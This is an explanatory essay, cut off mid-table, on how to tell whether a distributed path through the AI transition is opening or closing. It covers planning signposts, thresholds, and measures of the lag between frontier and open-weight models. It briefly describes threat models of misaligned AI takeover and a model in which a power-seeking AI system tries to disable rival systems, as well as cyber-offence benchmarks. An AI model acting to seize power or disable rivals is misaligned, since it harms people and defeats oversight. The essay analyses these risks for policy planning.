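# How to tell whether a distributed path through the AI transition is opening or closing

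## What a distributed path is and what it needs

A distributed path through the AI transition is a route to a safe outcome in which no single actor secures it for everyone. Many companies, states and research groups have capable AI, safety practices spread among them, and protective technology keeps pace with the new means of attack that AI creates. The AI transition is the move to a world with AI systems far more capable than people. In *Radical Optionality*, a 2026 essay on AI policy, Winter and Bullock start from the premise that a change at least as large as the Industrial Revolution may come within the next few years or decades. *How should we navigate explosive AI progress?*, an overview by the research nonprofit Forethought, lists problems that could arise even if the new systems did what their makers intended, including autocracies that rely on AI and races to grab resources in space.

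For the AI transition to go well, the world has to avoid a very large and irreversible failure. *Strategic Visions in AI Governance* (Delaney, Kostylew and colleagues) singles out takeover by misaligned AI (systems that pursue goals their makers did not intend), wars that grow out of competition over AI, and the concentration of power in a small group. A distributed path is appealing because of the last risk, since a plan that puts one actor in charge to prevent takeover and war would itself concentrate power.

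A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given date; the public frontier includes only released models. A follower is a developer or model behind the frontier. An open-weight model is one that anyone can download and run because its trained parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, are available to all. Its developer cannot recall it, and misuse is harder to prevent and trace, as IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions* notes. Compute is the computing capacity used to train and run AI models.

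### The main alternatives

Military planners use "theory of victory" to mean a description of what winning would look like and a credible account of how to get there. Convergence Analysis, a research group, applied the idea to AI in a 2024 essay. In the essay's account, the end state, or endgame, has to keep existential risk from AI (the risk of extinction or permanent disempowerment) negligible, with an expected time to failure of hundreds or thousands of years. It also has to leave people free to change course later. The essay compares a moratorium, an "AI Leviathan" and defensive acceleration as candidates.

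A moratorium is an international agreement to stop AI development beyond some threshold. While it holds, it meets both demands, since people keep the benefits of weaker systems and can lift the ban when they know more. It is hard to maintain because every state able to build advanced AI has military and economic reasons to cheat, and enforcement requires international institutions with real control over compute. Nuclear weapons were easier to control because they have one use, they require rare materials and large facilities, and a stolen bomb can't be copied the way a stolen model can.

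The Leviathan is one well-controlled AI system, or one agency equipped with it, strong enough to stop anybody else from building a rival. Shortly after Hiroshima and Nagasaki, Bertrand Russell similarly proposed that the United States use its temporary monopoly on the bomb to insist on disarmament almost everywhere else, even if that meant one or two wars. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) calls the modern case for a single dominant project the "dominance doctrine". The doctrine holds that once AI systems do most AI research, progress compounds and any gap between the leader and the rest can only widen. The leader then uses its lead to build weapons and defences that neutralise its opponents with little effort.

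If that is right, the distributed path closes whatever anyone prefers. But the doctrine assumes that the winner can control what it has built, which many of the people who expect equally fast progress doubt. Convergence Analysis also warns that a Leviathan built with a mistake may be impossible to correct, and that nobody has settled who should build it or how it would come to represent everyone's interests.

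Defensive acceleration aims to keep the protective uses of AI ahead of the harmful ones indefinitely. Convergence Analysis calls this plausible but challenging. Profit-seeking companies have no particular reason to favour protective technology, and engineers often cannot tell in advance whether an invention will mostly help attackers or defenders. If the plan also requires states to hold back offensive AI, it faces the same coordination problem as a moratorium. Convergence Analysis suggests that defensive acceleration may work better alongside another strategy than alone.

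Defensive acceleration and the distributed path overlap but differ, because one actor with a long lead could, in principle, develop the protective technology and hand it out. More detailed classifications separate the two. Delaney and colleagues distinguish nine visions, and BlueDot's *Visions of Victory*, a course unit built partly on their work, classifies visions by whether control is private or governmental and whether development is centralised or distributed. Some strategies fit none of the three endgames well. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes deterrence between rival powers. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) argues that the United States should build resilience and avoid disaster whichever way AI develops, without trying to win the race or slow it.

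Which route looks best depends on facts that nobody yet knows. *Analysis of Global AI Governance Strategies* favours cooperative development if alignment, the task of making AI pursue intended goals, is easy and there is plenty of time. If alignment is easy but timelines are shorter than five years, it leans towards one side seeking a strategic advantage, especially if offensive technology is likely to outpace defensive technology. If alignment is very hard and timelines are short or moderate, it points to a global moratorium. Anyone committed to the distributed path should therefore want to know early if conditions are starting to favour a rival strategy.

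### Buterin's d/acc

The best-known programme for the distributed path comes from Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain. His first essay on it, in 2023, objected both to people who wanted to race ahead with AI and to people who wanted to lock it down. The crypto news site Unchained quotes his complaint that too many of their plans "involve giving a small group of people extreme and opaque power". His alternative was d/acc, where the "d" stands for decentralised, democratic, differential and defensive.

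In the follow-up *d/acc*, Buterin (2025) describes the core idea as building technology that shifts the balance between offence and defence towards defence, without handing more power to central authorities. He explains why defence, decentralisation and acceleration are all needed by describing what happens when each is missing. Decentralised acceleration with no concern for defence may avoid a global dictatorship, but in a world that favours attackers it leaves a constant risk of catastrophe, or of someone posing as a protector and then holding power permanently. Defence without decentralisation makes the central authority a source of danger. Buterin's example is the World Health Organization, which for years did not acknowledge that Covid is airborne. Decentralised defence without acceleration gives up the gains of growth and lets whoever cheats on the slowdown get ahead.

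He illustrates success with an imagined pandemic in 2042. Cheap air testers detect the new virus from a single breath, filtered indoor air cuts transmission, and hospitals anywhere can make a vaccine from open instructions. About 60 per cent of people follow basic precautions, and the outbreak ends within two months without a lockdown, which nobody has the power to order.

The criticism Buterin found most compelling is that if human-level AI is three years away and superintelligence three years after that, there is no time to build all this, and somebody has to slow the dangerous work down. In response, he proposes legal liability, first for users and perhaps also for the owners of equipment that an AI hijacks, to give everyone a reason to secure their systems. His stronger measure is a pause button in industrial AI hardware. Chips would stop working unless they received weekly signatures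 from three international bodies, at least one of them with no military ties. The aim would be to cut the world's available compute by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two at a critical moment.

So d/acc is compatible with a temporary halt, provided that it binds everyone equally. Buterin regards both measures as stopgaps, because a laptop will probably be able to do whatever a supercomputer can do today in about five years. The pause gives people time to finish the defences.

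### Three conditions

A distributed path is open only while several actors stay capable, safe practice spreads among them, and defences arrive before attacks. Each condition can fail while the other two hold.

Having several capable actors matters partly because they catch one another's mistakes. Konwinski, in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, compares AI with medicine and aviation, which became safer because outsiders could challenge assumptions and find errors. He warns of what happened at Anthropic, a leading AI company, which in 2026 adopted a policy that could, without notice, worsen its product's answers for users who seemed to be training competing systems. Anthropic reversed the policy after researchers complained, but Konwinski doubts that the decision should have been the company's to make. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026) similarly argues that overlapping centres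 of authority make government more resilient, because others can still act if one fails.

*The Polarity Problem*, by Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein, models whether the leader could eliminate the others. In the model, the first autonomous, power-seeking AI system tries to disable every later one. It succeeds if the time it needs to prepare an attack is shorter than the second system's lag (how far it trails the first) plus the time the second system needs to prepare a defence. In one example, the average attack takes 30 units of time, the lag is 15 and a defence takes 3, so the chance that a single system ends up dominant is about 0.3 per cent. With an attack time of 6 and a lag of 60, that outcome is close to certain.

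Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein think a world with several powerful systems would be safer, but they also think the inequalities that produce a single winner are fairly likely. The actors in their model are machines that attack as soon as they can. Companies and governments are subject to laws, have allies and can reconsider, so the model probably overstates the danger for the period in which people still make the decisions.

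Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's case for preferring many systems also shows why safe practice has to spread. Suppose each new system has a one-in-ten chance of sharing human values. A single system gives humanity one chance in ten, while in a large population about a tenth of the systems will be on humanity's side, and a weak party can do well in a coalition. This holds only if the chances are independent. If developers all copy one training method with a hidden flaw, their systems will fail together, and having many is no safer than having one. But if sound methods stay inside one company, every new developer adds a careless actor. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein concede that even a well-aligned minority may not keep people from getting hurt in a long conflict between machines.

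A distributed path needs defences to be ready in time, because followers catch up on dangerous skills as well as useful ones. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that the wide spread of capable AI hackers and virologists would make it easier for rogue actors to cause a catastrophe. The time between a dangerous capability's first appearance and its general availability must be longer than the time defenders take to build and deploy protection.

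These conditions are in tension because a short lag keeps followers in contention and makes them harder for a leader to eliminate, but also gives hospitals and software maintainers less time to prepare. News that followers have closed half the distance to the frontier is therefore mixed.

### One cheap weapon

The strongest case against the distributed path applies regardless of who leads. Bostrom (2019), in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. He asks what would have happened if making an atomic bomb had required only a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. A ban on physics research would fail to keep the method secret, and nobody could confiscate all the glass. Sooner or later some nihilist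 or extortionist would destroy a city, and others would follow.

Bostrom hypothesizes that continued technological progress will at some point produce capabilities that make devastation extremely likely unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals from breaking the law, no institution reliably solves global coordination problems, and people's motives vary widely. By devastation he means something at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in global output that lasts over a decade. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

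Against such a technology, a distribution of power that looks healthy is a liability, because every additional capable actor might use the weapon and attackers can concentrate on the one gap that defenders have left. Even if followers trailed the frontier by only weeks and compute were spread over dozens of countries, the path could still be closed, so measures of how power is distributed cannot show that it is open.

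Current practice gives this worry some support. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) records that several companies added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons.

Decentralised power can be stable without a world government if attackers expect to lose more than they gain. Suppose an attacker gains G from success, loses L if caught, and faces a probability p that the defender detects and stops the attack. On average, the attacker comes out ahead only if (1 − p) × G is greater than p × L, that is, if p is below G/(G + L). If the loss is nine times the gain, a detection rate of just over 10 per cent is enough to deter. Better monitoring raises p, sanctions by other states raise L, and sturdier systems lower G. Buterin makes a political version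 of this argument, writing that decentralised and liberal societies do best where defence is easy, and that rule by the strongest is the likely result where it is hard.

Threats of punishment work on governments, criminals and companies, but not on what Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual", the few people who would destroy civilisation even if they would suffer badly for it. Protection against them has to work whatever their motive, as clean indoor air does against a released virus. Another protection is to control a narrow point in the supply chain. Bostrom suggests that a few closely monitored companies could provide DNA synthesis as a service, so that not everyone could buy a machine. A distributed path can include this kind of control because it restricts one dangerous input and leaves AI itself in many hands.

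Bostrom also allows that a vulnerability can close, once technology makes it reasonably affordable to stop the weapon from doing unacceptable damage. This can happen for one threat and not another, so a world with good software defences may still be highly vulnerable to an engineered pathogen. Measurements of defences will not show a black ball that nobody has drawn yet, and a person who thinks one is likely and near has good reason to reject the distributed path, however strong the defences against known threats become.

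## Choosing signposts and setting thresholds in advance

A signpost is an observable quantity or event, named in advance, that would change one's view of whether the distributed path is available. The idea comes from military planning. In the late 1980s RAND, an American policy research institute, was helping the US Army plan its doctrine up to thirty years ahead. The Army projected current trends into a likely future, which gave poor guidance once the Cold War order began to break up. In *Assumption-Based Planning*, Dewar, Builder and colleagues (1993) proposed that planners instead list a plan's assumptions and pick out those that could fail within the planning period. For each of these, planners define signposts, and then actions that help the assumption hold or prepare for its failure. A signpost in this method is an event or threshold that clearly shows an assumption has become more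 or less likely to fail.

They illustrate it with a case from Royal Dutch/Shell. Shell was considering a multibillion-dollar platform to extract gas from the Troll field in the North Atlantic. The investment assumed that gas prices would stay where they had been for nearly ten years. An informal agreement among European countries limited the Soviet Union to 35 per cent of their oil and gas markets, but a political thaw could end that limit and let in cheap Soviet gas. So Shell's planners worked out what a thaw would look like and listed people who might lead one. Their list included Mikhail Gorbachev and an economist he brought to Moscow in 1985 as his chief economic adviser. The case is good evidence that planners can find signposts for a change most people think unlikely. It is weaker evidence that signposts help, because Dewar and colleagues could only presume that Shell then followed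 its plan.

In *Assumption-Based Planning*, a later book on the method, Dewar says the assumptions worth watching are "load-bearing", meaning the plan collapses without them, and "vulnerable", meaning events could overturn them. In a plan for a romantic dinner, the assumption that the other person is free that evening is always load-bearing, but it is vulnerable on a first date and fairly safe on a spouse's birthday. Dewar also distinguishes shaping actions, which make an assumption more likely to hold, from hedging actions, which limit the damage if it fails. Taking an unreliable car to the garage beforehand is a shaping action, and asking a neighbour today whether one could borrow theirs is a hedging action.

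Dutch water managers later applied the idea using numerical thresholds. Haasnoot, van ’t Klooster and van Alphen (2018), in *Designing a monitoring system to detect signals*, describe the system for the Delta Programme, the Netherlands' national plan against floods and water shortage. The programme takes some measures now and keeps others in reserve. When a signpost reaches its critical value, the planners are meant to prepare the next measure, review the plan or commission more research.

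### From an assumption to a threshold

A distributed path depends on the three conditions, but each is too broad to monitor directly. For example, the condition that defences arrive before attacks can be narrowed to the assumption that hospitals can secure their software before a model able to break into it becomes free to download. If that assumption were failing, an observer would see open-weight models matching new hacking skills sooner after those skills first appeared, or hospitals taking longer to install fixes.

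Planners also have to write down their response at this stage. For example, they might shape the outcome by paying for teams that install fixes in the slowest hospitals, or take a hedging action such as rehearsing how to run a hospital with its network down.

An exercise from RAND's work for the Army helps identify signposts. The researchers asked 16 experts to imagine that they had been cut off from all news for thirty years and had to judge whether an Army doctrine still suited the world. Before answering, each expert could ask ten yes-or-no questions, none of which could depend on the answer to another. The experts then read one another's questions, revised their own and ranked them. Someone in the same position in 2030 who wanted to know whether the distributed path was open might ask whether one company owned more than half of the world's AI compute, or whether a private person could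 download a model that finds unknown flaws in hospital software. The format rules out questions like "Is power too concentrated?", which nobody could answer with a plain yes or no.

A threshold has to allow for delay. Haasnoot and colleagues work backwards from a tipping point, the condition at which the current plan stops meeting its goals. They set the deadline for a decision earlier than that point by the lead time, which is the time it takes to study, prepare and carry out the next measure. The signal should come before that deadline.

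The preparation window is the time defenders have between a dangerous capability appearing at the frontier and becoming widely available. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a plan fails if this window drops below four months, and that the window is shrinking by one month every quarter. If each reading arrives a quarter late and a response takes two quarters to organise, the response takes effect three quarters after the date the reading describes. The window will have shrunk by three months by then, so the threshold for starting a response should be seven months. Waiting for a reading of four months would make the response nine months too late.

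Setting the threshold in advance also protects against wishful reading. Dewar and colleagues looked for a signpost that the United Nations was taking over from the United States as the world's policeman. One UN intervention would not settle the question, and they thought interventions in all of the next seven conflicts would not either. They concluded that planners must judge what mix of supporting and opposing cases counts as a clear indication. Planners who make that judgement after seeing the cases can fit it to what they already believed. But Haasnoot and colleagues allow signposts and their critical values to change as knowledge improves. Such changes are safest if planners record the new value, with a date and a reason, before they see the next reading.

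Thresholds can also become unreliable when the test changes. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis, an independent tester of AI models, moved its Intelligence Index to a new version with harder tests. Globaia's *Artificial Intelligence Observatory* reports that almost every score fell by around six points. The new scale alone could have triggered a threshold such as "closing if no open-weight model reaches 50 points by December." A threshold should therefore name the version of the test it uses. A threshold in months of lag is more reliable, because an observer can recompute the lag within any one version.

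### Five tests for a signpost

Haasnoot and colleagues want a signpost to be measurable, timely and reliable, to convince the people who must act on it, and to connect with the institutions that would act. Dewar and colleagues add that the indication must be unambiguous and genuine, since an opponent may send false messages. These criteria need some adapting because AI companies hold much of the relevant data and have reasons to present it favorably. A good signpost for the distributed path can be measured by outsiders, is updated often, moves early enough to act on, is hard for interested parties to game, and gives a signal that is more likely if the path is opening than if it is closing (or the reverse).

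The signposts that give the earliest warning are often not the most persuasive. Haasnoot and colleagues distinguish environment signposts, which track the outside forces that threaten a plan, from performance signposts, which track whether the plan is still meeting its goals. Sea level is an environment signpost and flood damage is a performance signpost. Sea level usually gives the earlier and clearer signal, while flood damage depends on many things at once but is more likely to convince a minister. The choice of measure also affects how early a trend can be seen. The Delta Programme adds global mean sea level to its projections for the Dutch coast because the global figure has less noise, and adds average summer river flow because averages reveal a trend sooner than extremes do. For the distributed path, successful AI-assisted attacks on hospitals would be the persuasive signpost, but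 the harm would already have happened by the time it moved. A sensible set includes both kinds of signpost and puts the thresholds on the early ones.

The test of being more likely under one hypothesis is easy to state and hard to pass. Dai, Piao and colleagues (2026), in *CruxBench*, study which intermediate questions help to answer a larger one. If the larger question is whether the United States will have a recession within two years, asking whether investment in AI data centres will stall in the next six months is useful. Asking whether the economy will "show signs of weakness" is not, because nobody could settle it. They grade questions by their value of information, the average amount by which the answer reduces uncertainty:

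VOI = H(p) − [q × H(p₁) + (1 − q) × H(p₀)]

Here p is the current probability of the outcome, q is the probability that the answer to the intermediate question is "yes", and p₁ and p₀ are the revised probabilities of the outcome after a "yes" and a "no". The entropy, H, is 1 bit when the outcome has a 50% chance and 0 when it is certain either way.

The formula gives low scores to dramatic events that will probably never happen. Suppose an observer thinks the path is equally likely to be opening or closing. One possible signpost is a government seizing all its country's leading AI companies, which has a 2 per cent chance of happening this year. A seizure would cut the observer's confidence in an opening path from 50 to 5 per cent, but a year without one would barely change it. Another is an ordinary reading that is equally likely to come out high or low and would move the 50 per cent to 70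 or to 30. The seizure scores about 0.015 bits and the ordinary reading about 0.12, eight times as much. A likelihood ratio, which compares how probable an observation is under each hypothesis, would rank the seizure far higher because it leaves out the chance that the event occurs at all.

Dai and colleagues also provide some evidence that good signposts are hard to choose. They had eight language models write intermediate questions for 293 questions on Polymarket, a prediction market, then compared the market's average price in the 24 hours before and after each intermediate answer became known. Even the three strongest models, including GPT-5.4, did only slightly better than a baseline that used random moments. Scores closely tracked the models' general ability, so newer models probably do better. Several signposts drawn up by hand will probably still be uninformative.

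One candidate that does well on all five tests is the median number of days between the release of a fix for a critical software flaw and its installation on machines connected to the internet. Outsiders can estimate it every week by scanning public addresses and recording which software versions respond. The figure moves before a wave of attacks because slow patching helps make one possible. A sustained fall is much more likely if defences are keeping pace than if they are slipping. An administrator could disguise a version number, but faking the median would take thousands of administrators, who have no reason to cooperate. The scans miss machines on private networks, which in a hospital may include most of the important equipment.

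The number of AI companies that have signed a safety pledge is a weak signpost. Anyone can count signatures, so it passes the outsider test. But signatures tend to arrive in a burst when somebody organises a pledge, and then the number barely changes. Companies would sign if safe practice was spreading, but also if they hoped to delay regulation, so a high count hardly favours either hypothesis. Signing also requires almost nothing of them. A better signpost for the same assumption is the adoption rate of one named method, verified by someone other than the developer.

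### Whether a defence arrives in time

Setting thresholds for defence takes some arithmetic, most of which Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein supply. Their basic model, in which the leading AI system attacks and the second defends, gives the conditions for a single winner. In a later version, either system may attack, so the leader may have to defend against the second.

Let T be the time any new system needs to become capable of attacking or defending, L the lag, A the time to prepare an attack and D the time to prepare a defence. The leader starts at time zero and has its defence ready at T + D. The laggard starts L later, so its earliest attack comes at L + T + A. The attack succeeds if it comes first, which means that L + T + A is less than T + D. T appears on both sides and cancels:

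the lagging attacker succeeds if L + A < D

the defence holds if D < L + A

The same reasoning applies to human attackers and defenders. Time zero becomes the day a dangerous capability first appears at the frontier. L becomes the preparation window, which ends when an attacker can get the capability, and A is the time the attacker then needs to use it. D, the defence time, is how long defenders need to build and deploy a protection.

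Suppose a frontier model learns to find flaws in hospital software. Defenders need two months to find the flaws, two to write and test fixes, and five to get hospitals to install them, so D is nine months. An open-weight model matches the skill after six months (L), and a criminal group needs one more month to mount an attack (A). L + A is seven months, so hospitals are exposed for two months. If defenders had foreseen the capability and started three months before it appeared, they would have needed only six more months, and the fixes would have been in place a month before an attack was possible.

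In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Toner calls the window an "adaptation buffer". Toner says limited delay, such as keeping the newest models closed for a period, can widen it, and so can better forecasting of specific dangerous capabilities. Better forecasting has the same effect as the three-month head start in the example. Toner thinks permanent restriction doesn't work because the cost of reproducing any fixed level of capability keeps falling. A task that needs a world-class computing cluster today can often run on a high-end gaming chip within a couple of years.

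Defenders cannot easily shorten the time they need to fix a flaw. An analysis in Lawfare notes that AI has so far sped up the discovery of flaws more than the writing of fixes. Developers have to test each fix for conflicts, and system administrators have to test it again while keeping their services running. A faulty update can do widespread damage, as when one from the security company CrowdStrike disrupted airports around the world in 2024. More spending can help defenders. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein observe that if an attacker and a defender can each afford to find only one flaw, they will probably find different ones and the attack will work. A defender who can afford to find and fix nearly all of them is in a much stronger position.

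The inequality treats a defence as either complete or absent, but hospitals install fixes at different speeds, so the number still exposed falls gradually. It also assumes that the window opens when a capability appears at the frontier, but Toner warns that a new technique might suddenly make models already in circulation much better at hacking. L would then be zero, and defenders would have to finish in the time attackers take to prepare. Toner is also pessimistic about periods when several such threats arrive together, because the defences would compete for the same people and money.

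### The double meaning of a narrow gap

The lag L appears in both of Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's inequalities. A laggard under attack from the leader survives only if L is less than A − D, so a short lag protects it, but society is safe from a lagging attacker only if L is greater than D − A, so there a long lag is protective. The Centre for Future Generations describes this tension in policy terms in *Advanced AI possible futures*, where open-weight models prevent the concentration of power but require strong defences against misuse.

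If A and D were the same in both contests, either any sufficiently short lag would be safe or no lag would. They differ because the attacks differ. Suppose a leading state or company would need 24 months to prepare an attack that would disable a rival, and the rival would need six months to protect itself. The rival is safe while the lag is under 18 months. In the hospital example, the attack takes one month and the defence nine, so hospitals are safe while the lag is over eight months. Any lag between eight and 18 months is safe for both. If the lag fell from 12 months to five, someone tracking only the spread of power would see an improvement, but hospitals would be exposed. If hospitals needed 20 months to defend themselves, they would be safe only when the lag was over 19 months, so no lag would be safe for everyone. The distributed path would then stay closed, whatever the lag, until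 defence took less time.

The tension eases if different followers have different lags. A rival that keeps the leader in check can be another company that sells access to its model, monitors use and never publishes the trained parameters. An attacker who wants a tool that nobody can monitor or withdraw needs an open-weight model. A second company three months behind the leader and open-weight models twelve months behind would together satisfy both conditions in the example. An observer should record the lag of the nearest rival developer and the lag of the best open-weight model separately, and treat the theft of a closed model as reducing the second lag to almost nothing. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* estimates that closed models lead by about six months, which leaves six months to warn and prepare. That estimate concerns only the open-weight lag, and whether six months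 is enough depends on the defence time for each threat.

### Five families and their thresholds

The thresholds in the table below are examples, chosen by asking what would make the plan fail, without looking at current readings. Anyone who uses the table should set their own thresholds before looking at the data.

| Signpost family | Unit | Source | Updated | Opening direction | Example threshold |
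|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier-follower gaps | Months of lag, with the point gap as a cross-check | Independent testers who run the same tests on all released models | Monthly | Nearest rival close behind; open-weight models far enough behind for defences to finish | Closing if, on two readings in a row, the nearest rival trails by over 18 months or the open-weight lag is below defence time minus attack time |
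| Replication time | Months from the first demonstration of a named capability to its first independent match | Dated announcements, papers and model releases | At each match | Shorter for useful and protective capabilities; longer for dangerous ones | Closing if other developers match fewer than half of ten listed useful capabilities within 12 months |
| Compute concentration | Largest owners' share of world AI compute, in H100-equivalents | Chip sales, company filings and independent estimates | Quarterly | Falling share | Closing if one owner passes a third of the total or gains five percentage points in a year |
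| Adoption of safety methods | Adoption rate of a named method | Developers' documents and outside checks | Every six months | Rising, among followers as well as leaders | Opening if half of followers use the method within 18 months of its publication |
| Defensive deployment: cybersecurity | Median days from a published fix to its installation | Internet scans and vulnerability databases | Weekly | Falling | Opening if the median for critical flaws stays under 14 days for two quarters |
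| Defensive deployment: biosecurity | Share of DNA synthesis providers that refuse a disguised test order for a dangerous sequence | Authorised outside testers | Yearly | Rising | Opening if 95 per cent refuse; closing if the share falls between two tests |

The signposts in the table differ in quality. The biosecurity test is hard to game, but because it is run yearly, its results could be up to a year behind what models can do. Compute figures are based on estimates because owners don't publish full inventories. The usefulness of the replication list depends on which ten capabilities are on it, so someone without a stake in the result should choose them.

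The AI Power Disparity Index (AI-PDI) is a proposed measure that covers some of the same ground. It would be a regular composite measure of power among four groups: academia, civil society, the technology sector and governments. It adapts a scheme from the political scientist Robert Dahl, who analysed one actor's power over another in terms of its resources, the means of using them, the range of behaviour it can affect and how far it can change that behaviour. The index adds the burden on the first actor of exerting influence and on the second of complying. It would report all of these for every pair of groups. Panels of experts, answering anonymously over several rounds, would choose the indicators and data. The proposal sets out the concept and leaves the measuring to that process, so the index has no readings yet.

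The AI-PDI would capture influence that comes from how groups use their resources, which the table misses. Share of compute measures only a resource, while much of the technology sector's influence over universities comes from, for example, funding research and hiring academics. But the index's four groups are too coarse for tracking the distributed path. If one AI company absorbed all its rivals, the technology sector's power over the other groups might hardly change, although the path would have closed. The designers allow that the final index could split the sector into ten or so separate actors, which would help. They set no target, because some inequalities of power are desirable (governments should have more say over regulation than companies). The index also would not measure whether defences are ready.

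They are wary of adding different kinds of power into one number, and the same caution applies to signposts. Suppose the open-weight lag fell from ten months to five while the adoption rate of a safety method rose. An average of the two could stay level even though the hospitals in the example went from safe to exposed for three months.

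## Measuring the gap between frontier and follower models

On 3 December 2026 the most capable open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. Claude Fable 5.1, a closed model (one whose developer keeps the parameters private), had reached the same level 93 days earlier, according to *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026). Other 2026 estimates of this lag range from two months to ten. Much of the variation comes from choices people make before they look at any model, so anyone using the lag as a signpost should write those choices down.

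### Computing the lag and the point gap

The measurement has four steps: choose a capability scale, choose a group of followers, compute the lag, and compute the point gap.

The scale can be a single benchmark (a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule) or an index that merges many. A single benchmark is easier to interpret, but it stops separating models once they all do well. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) reports in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) that the Chinese open-weight model scores 98.6 per cent on a set of competition mathematics problems, against 100 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Judging by mathematics alone, the gap seems to have closed, but on ExploitBench, where a model has to build working attacks on part of the Chrome browser, GLM-5.2 scores 21.4 and GPT-5.5 scores 40.7.

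Which follower models to measure depends on the assumption being tested. The nearest rival company and the best open-weight model need separate measurements, and Chinese developers matter for the balance between states. The choice changes the measured gap a good deal. On the day Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind the frontier, the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

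Academic groups are the hardest to place relative to the frontier. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, lists Tülu 3 and OLMo 2, which the non-profit Allen Institute for AI built with university researchers, but gives neither a score on its main index. The performance of models that run on cheap hardware is a rough substitute. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of findings, includes an August 2025 result that models small enough for a consumer graphics card match the frontier within a year.

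The lag at release is the number of days between the first date on which a frontier model scored at least as high as the follower and the follower's release. The lag today is counted from the same starting date to the present, so it grows by a day every day until a better follower arrives. Raschka reports both for Kimi K3.1 Pro: 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, and 93 days on 3 December. The point gap is the best frontier score minus the best follower score on the same date.

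### How an index puts many benchmarks on one scale

Benchmarks use different units, and hardly any model has taken all of them. Item response theory, a method from educational testing, deals with both problems. CAISI gives every model an ability θ and every question a difficulty δ, and assumes that the chance of a correct answer is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

A model whose ability equals a question's difficulty succeeds half the time. One unit of extra ability raises that to 73 per cent, and one unit less lowers it to 27 per cent. A computer searches for the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the recorded results.

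Suppose model A has taken only an easy test and solved 50 per cent of it. Model B solved 73 per cent of the same test and 50 per cent of a harder one. B is then one unit more able than A, and the hard test is one unit harder than the easy one, so A should solve about 27 per cent of the hard test. CAISI used this method to estimate DeepSeek V4 Pro's score on one hacking benchmark from a subset of its tasks.

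The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) applies the same idea to whole benchmark scores. Epoch AI sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, has 130 points and GPT-5, from August 2025, has 150. To estimate the uncertainty, Epoch draws many random samples from its full set of benchmark scores and refits the index on each.

A single score per model hides differences between skills. On CAISI's scale for overall ability, GLM-5.2 matched a December 2025 model, but on its separate scale for hacking it matched a February 2026 model. Scores also change when a scale is refitted. OpenAI's o3 was about six points below GPT-5 in Epoch AI's October 2025 data, but the two were 2.7 points apart in the May 2026 data. A change in the point gap between editions is therefore not reliable evidence of a trend.

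### A worked example

Moonshot released Kimi K2.6 on 20 April 2026, and it scored 151.6 on the index. In Epoch AI's table, the highest score before November 2025 was GPT-5 Pro's 150.2. Google's Gemini 3 Pro was the first model to pass 151.6, with 153.5 on 18 November 2025. Kimi K2.6 therefore lagged by 153 days at release, or about five months.

GPT-5.4 Pro had the best score on 20 April, 157.7, so the point gap was 6.1. Three days later OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, which scored 159.4, and the point gap grew to 7.8. The lag at release was still 153 days, because the new model didn't change when the frontier first passed 151.6. A frontier release moves the point gap immediately, but the lag falls only when a follower improves.

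The 153-day lag could be too long or too short. Some strong models have no score, including Grok 4 Heavy and Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, both from the summer of 2025. If either had reached 151.6, the lag would be at least eight months. Kimi K2.6's score is also uncertain, with an interval from 148.4 to 159.3. A score at the lower end would mean counting from GPT-5's release in August 2025, for a lag of 256 days, while at the upper end no model then on sale would be ahead of Kimi K2.6.

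That range overstates the uncertainty, because much of the error affects all models together. For example, dropping an unreliable benchmark shifts many scores at once. Epoch therefore compares the two models within each random sample, and counts a follower as having caught up if it beats the older model in at least 5 per cent of samples.

This rule favors followers. If Kimi K2.6 passed that test against GPT-5.2 Pro, which scored 154.2 in December 2025, its lag would be counted from 5 February 2026, when two stronger models came out, and would shrink from 153 days to 74.

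The same table also lists gaps between rival companies. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, released on 16 April 2026, matched a level that Google had reached 56 days earlier. Meta's Muse Spark was 62 days behind when it was released on 8 April. Both gaps are far below the example threshold of 18 months for the nearest rival.

*Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (Raman, Fang and Chen, 2026) reports the same crowding in data from LM Arena, where people vote between pairs of answers, and OpenRouter, which passes users' requests to many companies' models. Developers improved most in the categories where they trailed, but kept their strengths. The nearest rival in coding may therefore not be the nearest in biology, so a threshold for one dangerous skill should be set on a scale that measures that skill.

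### What the estimates say and why they differ

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests hacking ability specifically. In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, models had five attempts at each of 70 tasks. The easiest could be done by a technical person without security training, and the hardest take an expert with ten years' experience. The models also attacked "The Last Ones", a simulated company network of about 20 machines. The attack takes 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours.

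| Estimate | Scale | Follower | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | Epoch Capabilities Index | Best open-weight models, January 2023 to October 2025 | 3 months on average (7 points) |
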